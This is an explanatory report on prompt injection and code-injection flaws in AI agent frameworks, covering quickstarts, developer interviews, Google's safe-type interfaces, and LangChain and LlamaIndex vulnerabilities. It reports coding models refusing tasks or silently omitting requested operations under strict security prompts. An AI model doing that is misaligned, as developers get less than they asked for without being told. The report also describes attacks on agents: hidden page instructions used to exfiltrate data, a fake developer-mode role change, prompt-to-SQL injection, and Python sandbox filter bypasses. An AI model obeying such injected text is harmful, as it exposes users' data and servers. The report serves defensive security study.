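Most frameworks have a quickstart, a page that takes a newcomer to a first working program. Four prominent quickstarts from 2026 show some of what newcomers see, though they are not a survey. They are LangChain's *Quickstart*; CrewAI's *Quickstart*, for a framework that organises agents into teams; and two from OpenAI, the *Quickstart* for its Agents SDK (a library that runs agents inside the developer's own program) and one for its Agents API (a service that runs them on OpenAI's computers).

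| Quickstart | Date of the version | Standing instructions in the first example | What the agent can do in the first example with a tool | Mention of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 12 May and 4 December 2026 | fixed text | get an invented weather report | none in the December version |
| OpenAI, Agents SDK | 25 October 2026 | fixed text | get one fixed sentence about history | none |
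| OpenAI, Agents API | 10 September 2026 | fixed text | write and run code in a sandbox | none |
| CrewAI | 8 July 2026 | text with a slot filled at run time | search the web | none |

CrewAI's first example is the only one of the four that inserts a variable into the agent's description. The description consists of a role, a goal and a backstory, and all three contain a slot for the research topic. The role, for example, is `{topic} Senior Data Researcher`. The topic is normally the fixed phrase "AI Agents", but if an outside event starts the program, the code takes the topic from the data sent with the event.

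If a developer adapts this example so that a form on a public website starts the agent, a stranger's text becomes part of the description of what the agent is and what it should do. The quickstart does not specify which chat role this description has when it reaches the model, so it may or may not end up in a system message. The example is safe as long as developers choose the topics themselves, but neither the code nor the surrounding text mentions this condition. On 5 September 2026, CrewAI's description on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, similarly recommended placeholders in the text of agents and tasks.

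LangChain's quickstart begins with a harmless tool, but its second example, presented as a "real-world agent", has a tool that downloads any web address the model supplies and returns the text unchanged. The agent only answers questions about *The Great Gatsby*, so there is little to steal. If a developer later gave it access to private data, an instruction hidden in a downloaded page could lead the model to request an address containing some of that data, which would send the data to whoever runs the server at that address. The tool also uses Python's standard `urlopen` function, which can open files on the developer's own machine as well as web pages, and the example does nothing to prevent this.

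Running code is an even broader power, but OpenAI's Agents API example confines it to a sandbox that the company hosts, so developers who follow the example get this protection. The page also advises keeping the account's secret key outside the sandbox, which gives newcomers some security advice when they need it.

Anthropic took a different approach in the quickstart for its own agent library, as of 4 May 2026. The first agent can read and edit the developer's files, and the program approves the edits automatically. Comments beside the two settings that allow this explain what they do, which is roughly what Huesmann and colleagues recommend. But a developer who copies the example still gets an agent that changes files without asking.

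These first examples are mostly safe as written. Problems arise when a developer replaces a fixed question with a customer's email, or a toy tool with a real one. OpenAI's Agents SDK quickstart encourages readers to keep the "same shape" and add capabilities step by step, which is reasonable advice for learning but leaves them to work out where untrusted input should go. A quickstart has to be short, and companies do publish guidance on prompt injection elsewhere, but the eye-tracking results suggest that many readers will not look for it. No experiment has yet compared what developers build after reading a quickstart with such guidance and one without it, so the guidance's effect on injection flaws can only be inferred.

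### What 28 agent developers knew

Many of the people who use these pages may never have heard of prompt injection. In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers in China, each of whom had built at least one agent outside a company. Only one of the 28 had a background in security or privacy. The researchers recruited 20 of them through the social network Rednote and the rest through WeChat and personal referrals. Eighty people answered a screening survey, and all 28 who met the criteria took part. The interviews averaged about 40 minutes and covered how the developers understood security and privacy, what they did about them, and what got in the way.

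When the developers talked about security, they mostly meant things that would upset or harm their users, such as false answers, leaked personal details, or unsuitable content for children. Only one brought up prompt injection without being asked, comparing it to attacks on databases. Eight recognised that someone might attack an agent with carefully written text, for example to extract its prompt or stored documents. One of the eight had seen an audience member send an on-screen comment to a digital character, pretending to use a developer mode and telling it to behave like a cat, after which the character started meowing.

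Ten developers had restricted their agents to fixed workflows because they did not trust the model to behave predictably. A fixed workflow also limits what an attacker can achieve by misleading the model, so these developers gained some protection by accident.

The participants had picked up what they knew from the news, social media, friends, colleagues, chatbots and their own users. Five could draw on corporate experience, and one participant had learned in a company's training how to counter prompt injection. Twenty-one rarely read formal documents, such as privacy policies, before building on another company's service. One said that reading them would make no difference because the service was necessary either way.

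The developers wanted more help from the platforms they used. Thirteen described the platforms as opaque, often because they could not tell what data the platforms collected. Individual developers asked for privacy advice within the ordinary documentation, step-by-step guides with reminders at the relevant points, and tools that would find vulnerabilities or encrypt sensitive data automatically. Most of these requests were about privacy, which is unsurprising because few of the developers had thought about injection. Nine said they had put off security until the product grew or faced a definite threat.

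Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may be more engaged than most independent developers, that their situation reflects Chinese law and platforms, and that the findings are self-reported. The researchers did not inspect the agents' code, so the number with injection flaws is unknown. A more important limitation for judging the influence of frameworks is that only two of the 28 volunteers worked mainly with a development framework such as LangChain. Thirteen wrote their own systems or called a model directly, and eight used platforms that require little or no programming.

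The interviews give some support to the rival explanation that developers write injection flaws because they do not know about the risk. But their not knowing also makes the framework's defaults more important, since a developer who has never heard of prompt injection can't opt in to a protection against it.

### When a coding model writes the program

Developers increasingly ask a coding model to connect their application to a framework. The model's code determines which functions the application uses, what settings it has and which text goes into which message. Framework developers have begun to write documentation for these models as well as for people. The LangChain and CrewAI quickstarts both invite readers, near the top of the page, to install add-ons for their coding assistants. One of LangChain's add-ons gives the assistant access to current documentation and examples. OpenAI offers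 its documentation in a plain-text format with an index.

This could help or harm security. Many people look only at the code on a page, but a model that receives the whole page also gets the explanatory text, so a warning there is more likely to affect the result. However, a model can also copy an unsafe pattern from an example into many applications whose developers have never seen the example. Models also learn from old public code, so correcting a framework's documentation does not remove the mistakes they have already learned.

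In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave 300 Stack Overflow questions containing vulnerable code to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. In half of the questions, other users had pointed out the vulnerability. The models warned about it only 12.6% to 40% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions.

In one of their examples, a developer downloading web pages with a Python library had turned off a safe default, the library's check of each server's certificate. The developer's question was about stray characters at the end of each address. All three models solved that problem, and none mentioned the disabled check. A human adviser might easily have done the same, but a developer who relies on the model for review would not know that anything was wrong.

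The models warned more often about exposed secrets and programs that fail to neutralise outside input (the category that includes SQL injection) than about files whose name or location outsiders could control. When they gave a warning, they usually explained the cause and the remedy more fully than Stack Overflow answers did. In a trial with 50 of the questions, adding a short request to address security vulnerabilities helped somewhat.

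A request for secure code is less dependable when the model writes the program from scratch. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a small Llama model 424 Python tasks involving operations that are easy to get wrong, such as running commands, handling files and using cryptography. They tried five versions of the standing instructions, from two short sentences to detailed requests for secure code, and checked the resulting code for weaknesses with two programs.

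Stricter instructions did not consistently reduce the number of weaknesses. With GPT-4o, high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, but low-severity findings rose from 32% to 43.5%. This is an improvement if the high-severity findings are the ones attackers can exploit, but automatic severity ratings are only a rough guide to that. Stricter instructions also sometimes led the models to omit or replace an unsafe operation that the task had explicitly requested. This may make the program safer, but the developer may not notice that it differs from what they asked for.

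In the experiment, GPT-4o failed to produce usable code for 338 of the 424 tasks when given the shortest instructions, often because it refused. With the more detailed instructions, it failed on only 37 to 52 tasks. A simple count of weaknesses could therefore make the shortest instructions look safest just because the model wrote very little code. To avoid this, Urmi and colleagues assessed security only among the programs the models wrote, but those programs still came from different sets of tasks.

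*WildCode Revisited*, by Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), analyzes 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that contained code. Users seldom asked about the security of the code they requested, and the researchers found that it was often inadequate. Similarly, most of the freelancers in the password study left out protection that the client had not requested. When a developer has a model write the code, the developer may rely on the model to raise security, while the model may leave it out because the developer did not ask.

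All these measurements come from models several generations old. Urmi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, for example, while OpenAI's quickstart of October 2026 uses GPT-6 Astra. The percentages should not be applied to the assistants developers use now. How a request affects the result may change more slowly, but that also needs testing on current models.

There is less evidence about how models use particular security libraries. Neither Sajadi and colleagues nor Urmi and colleagues built their tests around one library, so their results can't separate the effect of an interface from the difficulty of the task. Khanmohammadi and colleagues list one project from 2024, APILOT, that looked specifically for misused programming interfaces in Python code written by GPT-4. A similar study of agent frameworks would be fairly cheap, because researchers could have a model write the same agent hundreds of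 times with each framework instead of recruiting programmers.

Such a study would need to examine how models respond to errors. Many coding assistants run the programs they write and revise them when something fails, so an interface that rejects an unsafe string could lead the model to change its code. Putting the customer's notes in the shop's system message raises no such error. Even when there is an error, the quickest way to remove it may be to turn off the protection, as in the Stack Overflow answers that fixed certificate errors by accepting every certificate.

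## SQL and HTML libraries that refuse unsafe strings

Some database and web libraries raise an error when a developer passes them text of unknown origin. Google required tens of thousands of its engineers to use such libraries and published figures on the vulnerabilities found afterward. These figures are some of the best evidence from production software that an interface can prevent injection flaws.

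### One query written two ways

The shop's search tool joins a fixed piece of SQL to a city name:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = '" + city + "'")
```

This works for Leeds. For the Italian city of L'Aquila, the database receives the following text:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = 'L'Aquila'
```

The database's parser, which works out the structure of a query, reads the value as `L`, finds a stray word that makes no sense as SQL, and reports an error. An attacker can deliberately change the query's structure in the same way the customer did by accident. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes a password reset form in which an attacker's text changes whose password the query resets, which could let the attacker take over the administrator's account.

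A parameterised query avoids this:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = ?", (city,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database parses the query before it fills in the city, so the developer's text alone determines the query's structure, which is a comparison between one column and one value. An apostrophe in the city's name is then treated as an ordinary character, and nobody has to detect or remove dangerous characters.

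A placeholder in a SQL query can stand only for a value. If customers can choose which column to sort by, the program has to put the column's name in the query text, and it should pick that name from a list the developer wrote.

Parameterised queries are also opt-in, because `execute` accepts both versions of the code. In a 2024 interview with OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, Christoph Kern of Google said injection flaws persist because interfaces like this interpret a string and leave the developer to make sure it is safe.

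*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes a helper function that pastes a search condition into a query. Anyone who calls the helper, directly or through other functions, must know that the condition has to be trustworthy, so a reviewer may have to read the whole program to check one query. Kern recommends putting every risky operation inside a module that is safe to call with any argument its types allow.

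### Four stages of escaping

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the equivalent flaw in web pages. An attacker gets code into a page that someone else opens, and the browser runs it with that person's access to the site. *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) describes a photo-sharing site that shows a notice when one user invites another to view an album. The program joins the album's title to some HTML and assigns the result to `innerHTML`, a property whose value the browser parses as HTML. If the title contains HTML that runs a script, the script runs in the invited user's browser.

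A page reaches the browser as a single piece of text, and HTML has no equivalent of SQL's placeholders. Web developers therefore rely on escaping, rewriting special characters so that the parser reads them as plain text. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, and the browser displays a less-than sign instead of starting a tag.

A user's profile page, simplified from one of Kern's examples, shows how escaping developed:

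```html
<p>{name}</p>
<a href="{blog}">My blog</a>
<div>{about}</div>
```

With manual escaping, the developer calls an escaping function for each value. One forgotten call creates a flaw, and a large application can have thousands of paths for data to reach a page. Reviewers can't easily tell which calls are missing, because trusted and untrusted values often come from the same database. Kern reports that training and code review at Google reduced the number of flaws but never gave much confidence that none remained.

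With automatic escaping, the template engine (the library that fills the slots) escapes every value. This makes `name` safe but not `blog`. A web address that begins with `javascript:` tells the browser to run the rest as code when someone clicks the link, and it may contain no characters that HTML escaping changes. GMO Flatt Security examined XSS reports from 2024 and found that the standard protection in web frameworks often does not cover link addresses or JavaScript. *DjangoChecker* (Steinhauser and Tůma, 2020) presents a tool for finding such XSS flaws in applications that sanitise all their inputs.

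With contextual escaping, the engine parses the HTML around each slot and handles the value accordingly. It escapes `name` and checks that `blog` starts with an acceptable prefix such as `https`. The `about` slot is harder because it should contain bold text and links, and escaping would display their tags as text. In Kern's example, a developer has turned escaping off for that slot, assuming that the site's text editor produced only harmless formatting. But an attacker can send text to the server without using the editor.

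Strict contextual escaping doesn't let developers turn escaping off, and templates can only include other templates that follow the same rules. The `about` text therefore needs another way to reach the page unescaped, which Google provided with types.

### Google's safe HTML types

`SafeHtml` is an object that holds a string. In Kern's example, the server passes the `about` text through a sanitiser, which removes any markup that could run code and returns a `SafeHtml` object. The template engine inserts this object unchanged but escapes every ordinary string.

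The program treats all strings as untrusted, so it doesn't need to track which ones are dangerous. On most pages this makes little difference, because nearly all values are plain text or ordinary web addresses that look the same to the reader after escaping.

Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021), in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google extended the idea to code that runs in the browser. They defined six safe types, including `SafeHtml` for markup and `SafeUrl` for links. They then wrapped each dangerous browser function in a version that accepts only the matching type, and changed the compiler to reject direct use of the originals. If `comment` is a string from a website visitor, the result looks like this in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

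```ts
document.write(comment);                    // error: banned function
safeDocumentWrite(document, comment);       // error: not SafeHtml
safeDocumentWrite(document,
                  SafeHtml.sanitize(comment));   // compiles
```

A developer can obtain a safe value in four ways:

- from text written directly in the source code, which an attacker can't control
- from a sanitiser
- from a template with strict contextual escaping
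- from a conversion function that accepts any string, if a security expert has reviewed that particular use

The compiler check is deliberately simple. It rejects every use of a banned function without analysing where the argument came from, which makes it fast enough to run on every compilation. Developers see the error, often with a suggested fix, while they are still working on the code. The check guards against mistakes more than against malicious developers, who can evade it because JavaScript and TypeScript let programmers override a value's type. Wang and colleagues consider evasion a negligible problem at Google, since such code looks strange and reviewers notice it.

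The two papers report XSS flaws in three Google applications:

| Application | Before adoption | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kern (2014): large application with over 1,000 templates | 31 in 2012 | 4 in the year to mid-2014 |
| Kern (2014): second application of similar size, still converting | 21 in 2012 | 9 in the year to mid-2014 |
| Wang and colleagues: actively developed application, browser code only | 10 in the year before | 2 during the year of adoption, 1 in the year after |

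These are large reductions, but Kern calls the 2014 figures anecdotal. The number of flaws found also depends on the application's size, the developers' training and how hard people look for flaws. The team in the third row was an early adopter that spent about a year rewriting old code, and careful rewriting might have removed some flaws whatever method the team used.

The company-wide evidence is more convincing. Google made the checks compulsory for all JavaScript in early 2018 but exempted existing code that would have failed them. Over the following years, XSS in browser code fell as a share of the serious vulnerabilities that outside researchers reported. A growing share of the XSS flaws they still found was in old code that did not use the safe functions, even though the amount of exempt code was shrinking.

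The old code works as a rough comparison group because better training or greater vigilance would probably have reduced flaws in old and new code alike. The comparison is imperfect, since outsiders had had longer to search the old code and the researchers were evaluating their own company's method. It is still closer to a test of the interface than a before-and-after count would be.

Developers had little extra work to do. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of Google's more than one million JavaScript files had an exemption. During the first months of large-scale use, the security team received fewer than eight exemption requests a week. After an initial campaign to clean up old code, developers asked about one question a week on the company's internal forum, while submitting some 10,000 changes involving JavaScript each week.

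Google applied the same principle to databases. Its `TrustedSqlString` type lets developers build a query only from text in the source code, and they have to pass values through placeholders. Kern writes in his 2025 report that this approach has nearly eliminated XSS and SQL injection at the company.

### Trusted Types in the browser

Google's method depends on a compiler that every developer has to use. Trusted Types, a browser standard that grew out of it, performs a similar check while the page is running. The developer defines a policy, which is a set of functions that turn strings into trusted objects:

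```js
const policy = trustedTypes.createPolicy("comments", {
  createHTML: (input) => DOMPurify.sanitize(input),
});

box.innerHTML = comment;                      // TypeError
box.innerHTML = policy.createHTML(comment);   // accepted
```

DOMPurify is a widely used sanitiser. The error on the fourth line appears only if the site's server sends the browser the `require-trusted-types-for` setting. The browser then rejects ordinary strings at places that interpret text as HTML, JavaScript or the address of a script, as MDN's *Trusted Types API* explains. A second setting limits which policies the page may create. Chrome and Edge have supported Trusted Types since May 2020, Safari since September 2025 and Firefox since February 2026, according to URIports' *Beyond script-src*.

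Trusted Types are opt-in, and the browser does not check whether a policy does anything useful. Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz point out in *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting* that a default policy could approve every string automatically, which would remove all the errors without making the site any safer.

Many developers also struggle to write a good policy. In *Trust Me If You Can*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues asked 13 people with web development experience to add Trusted Types to a small web application that included common third-party components, such as Google Analytics and a Twitter feed. Participants could use any source of help, and after the first few interviews the researchers also supplied the standard setup code.

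Only seven of the 13 participants produced a secure HTML sanitiser, all by using an existing library. Attackers could easily have bypassed every sanitiser that participants wrote themselves. Some of these removed script tags but ignored the other ways HTML can run code. Five participants reused their HTML sanitiser for JavaScript, where it changed the less-than sign in a loop and broke the program. Trusted Types leave the developer to work out which sanitiser suits each context.

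Ten participants completed the usability questionnaire that Acar and colleagues had used for the Python libraries. Trusted Types averaged 58.75, below PyCrypto's 64. Ten of the 13 participants thought less of Trusted Types after trying them. The sample is small, and adding protection to existing code is harder than starting with it. Still, the study shows that an interface can refuse unsafe strings and leave the hardest part to its users.

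Google itself had better results with Trusted Types. Roth and colleagues cite a 2021 report that the company had deployed it on 130 services and had seen no XSS in the browser code of the protected applications. Google has specialists who can write and review policies, which may account for much of the difference.

Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) describes `setHTML`, a new browser function that sanitises HTML before inserting it into the page, so developers no longer need to supply a sanitiser. A site can allow `setHTML` and use Trusted Types to block the older functions, often without writing a complex policy.

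### Python's LiteralString

A sanitiser can make a visitor's comment harmless because the comment doesn't need to run any code, but a database query has to remain executable. In *Arbitrary Literal String Type* (PEP 675), Srinivasan and Bleaney (2021) argue that no function could reliably work out which parts of a finished query an attacker had added. Their proposal for Python relies instead on where the text came from.

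A literal is a string that appears in the program's source code. A function whose argument has the type `LiteralString` accepts only literals and strings made entirely from literals:

```python
def execute(sql: LiteralString, values=()): ...

query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = ?"
if newest_first:
    query += " ORDER BY placed DESC"
execute(query, (city,))                                  # accepted

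execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = '{city}'")   # type error
```

A type checker, which looks for mismatched types before the code runs, follows the strings through the program. Joining two literals gives another `LiteralString`, but joining a literal to an ordinary string gives an ordinary string. The last line fails because `city` could contain anything. Developers who already write safe queries usually don't have to change their code.

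In a sample of open-source projects that used Python's `sqlite3` database library, Srinivasan and Bleaney found that about 67% of calls to `execute` passed a literal directly and about 33% passed a variable. Some of those variables would have held safe queries built from literals, so 33% is an upper limit on the share of unsafe calls. A type checker with `LiteralString` could tell the safe variables from the unsafe ones, whereas simpler scanning tools tend to reject both.

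`LiteralString` has several limits:

- Python doesn't enforce it when the program runs. Developers who never use a type checker get no protection, and others can suppress the error. Srinivasan and Bleaney acknowledge that a check at run time would be more robust, but it would have required changes to Python's basic string type.
- It works only where a library declares it. They proposed adding it to the type descriptions for `sqlite3`, whose documentation could only warn developers against building queries from outside input.
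- It establishes who wrote the text, not whether the text is sensible. A literal query can still delete the wrong rows.
- Some programs have good reason to run other text, such as a data analysis tool whose users write their own queries.

Srinivasan and Bleaney also considered a simpler design in which developers would wrap queries in a `SafeSQL` type. They rejected it because a hurried developer could wrap an unsafe string just as easily as a safe one. With `LiteralString`, the type checker infers the type from the code, so developers don't have to declare that a string is safe. *Revisiting tag libraries in light of generated code insecurity* suggests another way to preserve the distinction, using a short string prefix that coding models could easily learn to add.

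### Escape hatches with alarming names

Nearly every strict interface needs an escape hatch, a way to bypass its protection for legitimate tasks, and designers often give it an unpleasant name. React, a library for building web pages, escapes ordinary text automatically but inserts raw HTML through `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Browsers have `setHTMLUnsafe`, and Google's database library keeps its unchecked queries in a package called `unsafequery`. Django's equivalent, `mark_safe`, tells Django to trust a string as it is, but a newcomer could easily think it makes the string safe.

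No published experiment appears to have tested whether such names change what developers do. Google told NIST, the US standards agency, that developers very rarely use the labelled exemptions in its code, but each one also requires an expert's approval, which may deter people far more than the name does. The experiment by Gorski and colleagues is only loosely related, because their warning came with advice, while a name like `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` doesn't include an alternative. Developers may also stop noticing a name after seeing it many times in working examples. Researchers could test whether a name affects developers by giving two groups the same library with only the name of one function changed.

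Alarming names have a more certain benefit for reviewers, who can find every use with a text search. Rust similarly requires programmers to mark code that could corrupt memory as `unsafe`, so reviewers know which parts need the closest attention. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the name frightened the programmer, but it does require someone to review the code.

### Why these fixes worked

SQL and HTML have fixed grammars, so a library author can work out exactly how a parser will treat a value in a given position and guarantee that a city name, for example, is parsed only as data. With a language model, a type can record who wrote part of a prompt but can't guarantee how the model will treat that part.

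The sinks were also few enough to list. Wang and colleagues went through the HTML specifications by hand and sorted the dangerous browser functions into five kinds. Such a list can miss undocumented browser behaviour, but most of the work only had to be done once. Agent frameworks could list the sinks in the tools they supply, since databases, shells and code interpreters are already known to be sinks. If a framework's database function required a `LiteralString`, a type checker would reject the shop's original search tool, because the `city` that the model supplies is an ordinary string.

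Google also had unusual control over its code. Wang and colleagues list compulsory code review, a single shared repository, designated owners for certain files and a single build system as conditions that made adoption easier. The maintainers of an open-source agent framework have no such control over the applications that use it. They can change the types their own functions accept, but developers can stay on an old version or call the database directly. Google's rollout would still be a useful model for them, because it applied the rule to new code immediately and gave existing code an exemption that teams could remove gradually.

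Finally, Google has engineers review new uses of unchecked SQL and other restricted functions. They take turns, with one engineer at a time working part-time to cover hundreds to thousands of active developers. A large company can easily spare that time, but independent developers like those Zhang and colleagues interviewed have no company to provide a reviewer.

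## How LangChain and LlamaIndex ran what the model wrote

A type such as `LiteralString` can protect a database because the developer writes the query and outsiders supply only the values. Some tools in agent frameworks can't work this way, because they exist to let a language model write a whole query or program, which the framework then runs. LangChain and LlamaIndex both offered such tools. Security researchers reported these tools as vulnerabilities, but the maintainers did not always agree.

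### PALChain

PALChain was a LangChain component for questions that involve calculation. It asked the model for a Python program instead of an answer, ran the program and returned the result. One of LangChain's own tests gave it a puzzle about how many pets some people own. Reduced to its core, PALChain did this:

```python
code = call_model("Write a Python program that answers: " + question)
exec(code)
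```

Python's `exec` is a sink that runs any string as code, so anyone who could write the question could ask for a program that read the server's files instead of one that counted pets. Developers may not have suspected this, because they created the component with a function called `from_math_prompt` and gave it a question in English.

At first, PALChain ran the model's code without checking it. The flaw appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2023-98* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database dated 3 July 2023. LangChain responded with a filter. As the security company Palo Alto Networks describes it, the filter parsed the model's program before running it, and could reject import statements and calls to four functions:

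```python
BLOCKED = ["system", "exec", "execfile", "eval"]
```

The first of these functions runs a shell command, and the other three run more Python.

Later that month, LangChain moved PALChain to a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, along with its other components that had a CVE (an entry in the main public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). In *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*, LangChain (2023) explained that it wanted to separate risky experiments from code that was ready for production. But the move made "zero changes to functionality", as LangChain told its contributors. According to the LangChain migration guide, developers could keep using PALChain by changing one line:

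```python
from langchain.chains import PALChain                   # before
from langchain.experimental.pal_chain import PALChain   # after
```

The word "experimental" might alert a reviewer, as alarming names in web libraries do. But in the seven top-level comments under the announcement, people discussed build errors, failed imports and which components would move, and nobody asked how to run the code safely.

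On 29 August, Gruevski (2023) warned in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* that sandboxing Python is very hard and that LangChain's filter was no substitute for a proper sandbox. Gruevski also told developers not to use PALChain on untrusted input.

Three days later, Palo Alto Networks reported a way around the filter. Python has a built-in function that imports a module when given its name as a string. The filter missed calls to this function because they are not import statements and the function was not on the list. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day and later added the function to the list. OSV's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) covers this flaw.

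OSV's *LangChain Experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2024) describes another bypass, which followed in February 2024. Python objects hold references to their own classes, and a program can follow these references to a dangerous function without importing anything or using a blocked function's name. LangChain blocked eight special names that attackers could use to do this. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, by Shen, Dai and colleagues, quotes a LangChain developer who changed the patch's title because "I don't think we can claim that it fixes arbitrary code execution". The final title in LangChain's *Commit Graph* describes the change only as one to "enhance protection".

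Shen and colleagues describe the move to the experimental package as LangChain's compromise after these patches. But LangChain's announcements show that the move came before both bypasses, so developers who had changed their import line were using the package in which researchers found the bypasses.

A blocklist was a poor defence because Python offers many ways to reach the same function. An allowlist, which accepts only named operations, is much stronger. Shen and colleagues object that it would remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. Their objection is good for a general coding agent but weaker for PALChain, since a puzzle about pets needs little more than arithmetic.

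An allowlist can also fail if its code is faulty. Langroid, another agent framework, restricts model-written expressions to a list of approved operations on data tables. This restriction is on by default, according to Langroid's *code injection protection*. An advisory published by GitLab describes a bypass in which one of the checks returned `False` for invalid input instead of raising an error, and the filter left some dangerous special names accessible.

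### LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL retriever

LlamaIndex's `NLSQLRetriever` lets people query a database in ordinary language. It fills a prompt template with the user's question, a description of the tables and the name of the SQL dialect. It then extracts a query from the model's reply and runs it:

```python
prompt = template.format(question=question, schema=tables, dialect=dialect)
sql = extract_sql(call_model(prompt))
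return db.run_sql(sql)
```

A question about total sales produces a harmless query, but a user could also ask in plain English to delete a table of student records. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gives the deletion example in *CVE-2024-23751* and lists five LlamaIndex components with this flaw.

A parameterised query would not help here, because the feature exists to let the model write the query's structure. The protection has to come from the database account, which can be limited to reading certain tables. In its security notice, LangChain gave similar advice for its own components that generate SQL.

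The GitHub Advisory Database's *SQL injection in llama-index* (2024) rated the flaw critical and listed no patched version. Four days later, the security company Snyk published its own advisory, *SQL Injection* (2024), but eventually revoked it. The amended version states that "this was deemed not a vulnerability".

A LlamaIndex maintainer quoted by Shen and colleagues argued that exploits will always exist for a feature like this, and that "it's the developers role to use this feature safely". The maintainer meant developers who build applications with LlamaIndex. The project's security policy generally excluded SQL vulnerabilities from bug bounties and CVEs.

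LlamaIndex did fix SQL injection in queries that its own code assembled. Version 0.12.28 corrected such flaws in several of its connections to vector databases (stores that search documents by similarity), according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *llama_index vulnerable to SQL Injection* (2025). Shen and colleagues describe the same flaw in `DuckDBRetriever`, which pasted the user's search text between quotation marks in a query, just as the shop's search tool did with a city. In such cases the search text is clearly data, and a placeholder can make the database treat it as data without any loss of function.

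The maintainers did not apply this distinction consistently. In `JSONalyzeQueryEngine`, the model also wrote the SQL, and an attacker could use that SQL to create files on the server. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-12911* lists the remedy as a move to LlamaIndex's experimental package.

Pedro and colleagues had studied the same danger in LangChain, calling it prompt-to-SQL (P2SQL) injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) summarises their work. Pedro and colleagues' test chatbot could run any SQL statement on every table, so an outsider with no database access could get a copy of the users table by asking the chatbot for it. Prompt instructions forbidding dangerous operations did not reliably prevent such attacks.

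They also tried an indirect attack, in which the attacker adds a record that misleads the model when another user asks about job postings. A read-only account would not prevent this, because the chatbot only has to read the record and give a false answer.

### What 221 vulnerabilities had in common

The 221 vulnerabilities that Shen and colleagues collected from 50 agent applications can show how typical these two histories are. They chose the 50 most popular of 123 projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars each. Their term "agent app" covers frameworks such as LangChain as well as finished products. They took the vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue, the projects' security advisories and GitHub issues, then assigned each one to the component at fault.

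| Component | Vulnerabilities | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | missing checks on users' privileges (34) |
| Tools | 68 | unfiltered model output used as an argument (52) |
| Display of results | 29 | malicious scripts in the browser without the model's involvement (25) |
| Document retrieval | 12 | loading untrusted documents (9) |
| Parsing of model output | 7 | faulty parsing of particular outputs (7) |
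| Prompt management | 5 | unsafe user input in prompt templates (3) |
| Model | 3 | loading untrusted model settings (2) |
| Other | 2 | fault outside the application (2) |

Most of the vulnerabilities could have occurred in any web application, but Shen and colleagues classified 82 of them (37%) as specific to agents. The most common cause overall was a tool that accepted the model's output without adequate filtering, as PALChain and the LlamaIndex retriever did. This caused 52 of the 68 tool flaws. In another 15, the user's input reached the tool directly.

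Code injection was the most common type of vulnerability, with 48 cases, and the most severe on average, at 9.24 out of 10. Many of the tools were designed to run code or queries, so an attacker who misled the model did not need to find a second flaw.

LLMSmith, an earlier project by Tong Liu and colleagues, searched specifically for paths from user input through the model to functions that run code. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, it found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVEs. This confirms that the pattern was common, but searches like this may also have increased the pattern's share of Shen and colleagues' collection.

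### Why prompt templates account for only three

Only three of the 221 vulnerabilities are listed as unsafe user input in a prompt template. This seems very few, since nearly every agent puts outside text into a prompt. For several reasons, the count is probably a poor measure of how often developers write such flaws.

- Shen and colleagues gave each vulnerability one root cause. The LlamaIndex retriever pastes the user's question into a template and then runs the model's query, but they use it as an example of a tool flaw. Many of the other 51 cases must also have begun with untrusted text in a prompt.
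- They collected flaws in popular public projects. If a shop's developer puts customer notes in a system message, the flaw is in the shop's private code, and nobody is likely to request a CVE for it.
- Their threat model concentrates on attackers who want to take over a server, steal its data or run scripts in users' browsers. An email that persuades an agent to approve a refund may do none of these.
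- People are more likely to report a fault that they can demonstrate every time. A prompt injection may work on one model and fail on the next, and a maintainer can reasonably call it a model failure.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) allowed several labels per case and found much more prompt injection. The study covered 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. The advisories' official weakness categories were familiar ones, led by code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22), which means rebuilding program objects from untrusted data.

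These categories describe the faulty code but don't show whether an attacker reaches it through a model. For example, a flaw in spacy-llm, a library for using language models in text processing, was officially classified as code injection, although an attacker would reach it through a prompt template.

Shifat and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen advisories about software that uses or supports language models. Two of them independently labelled each advisory with one or more risks from a list published by OWASP, a software security organisation. They labelled 18 advisories with prompt injection, 12 with unsafe handling of model output, and 20 with excessive agency (giving the model too much power to act). Ten of the 12 advisories labelled with unsafe output handling also involved prompt injection.

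The samples, dates and labelling rules all differ, so the difference between 18 in 100 and 3 in 221 does not mean that prompt injection became more common. It does suggest that a count that assigns each flaw a single cause will record the sink and leave out the prompt. Like any count of published vulnerabilities, Shifat and colleagues' figure can't show how common the flaw is in private applications.

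### Fixes that failed

Developers attempted to fix 159 of the 221 vulnerabilities that Shen and colleagues collected, with a median time of 11 days. They acknowledged another ten without fixing them, and ignored or disputed the remaining 52.

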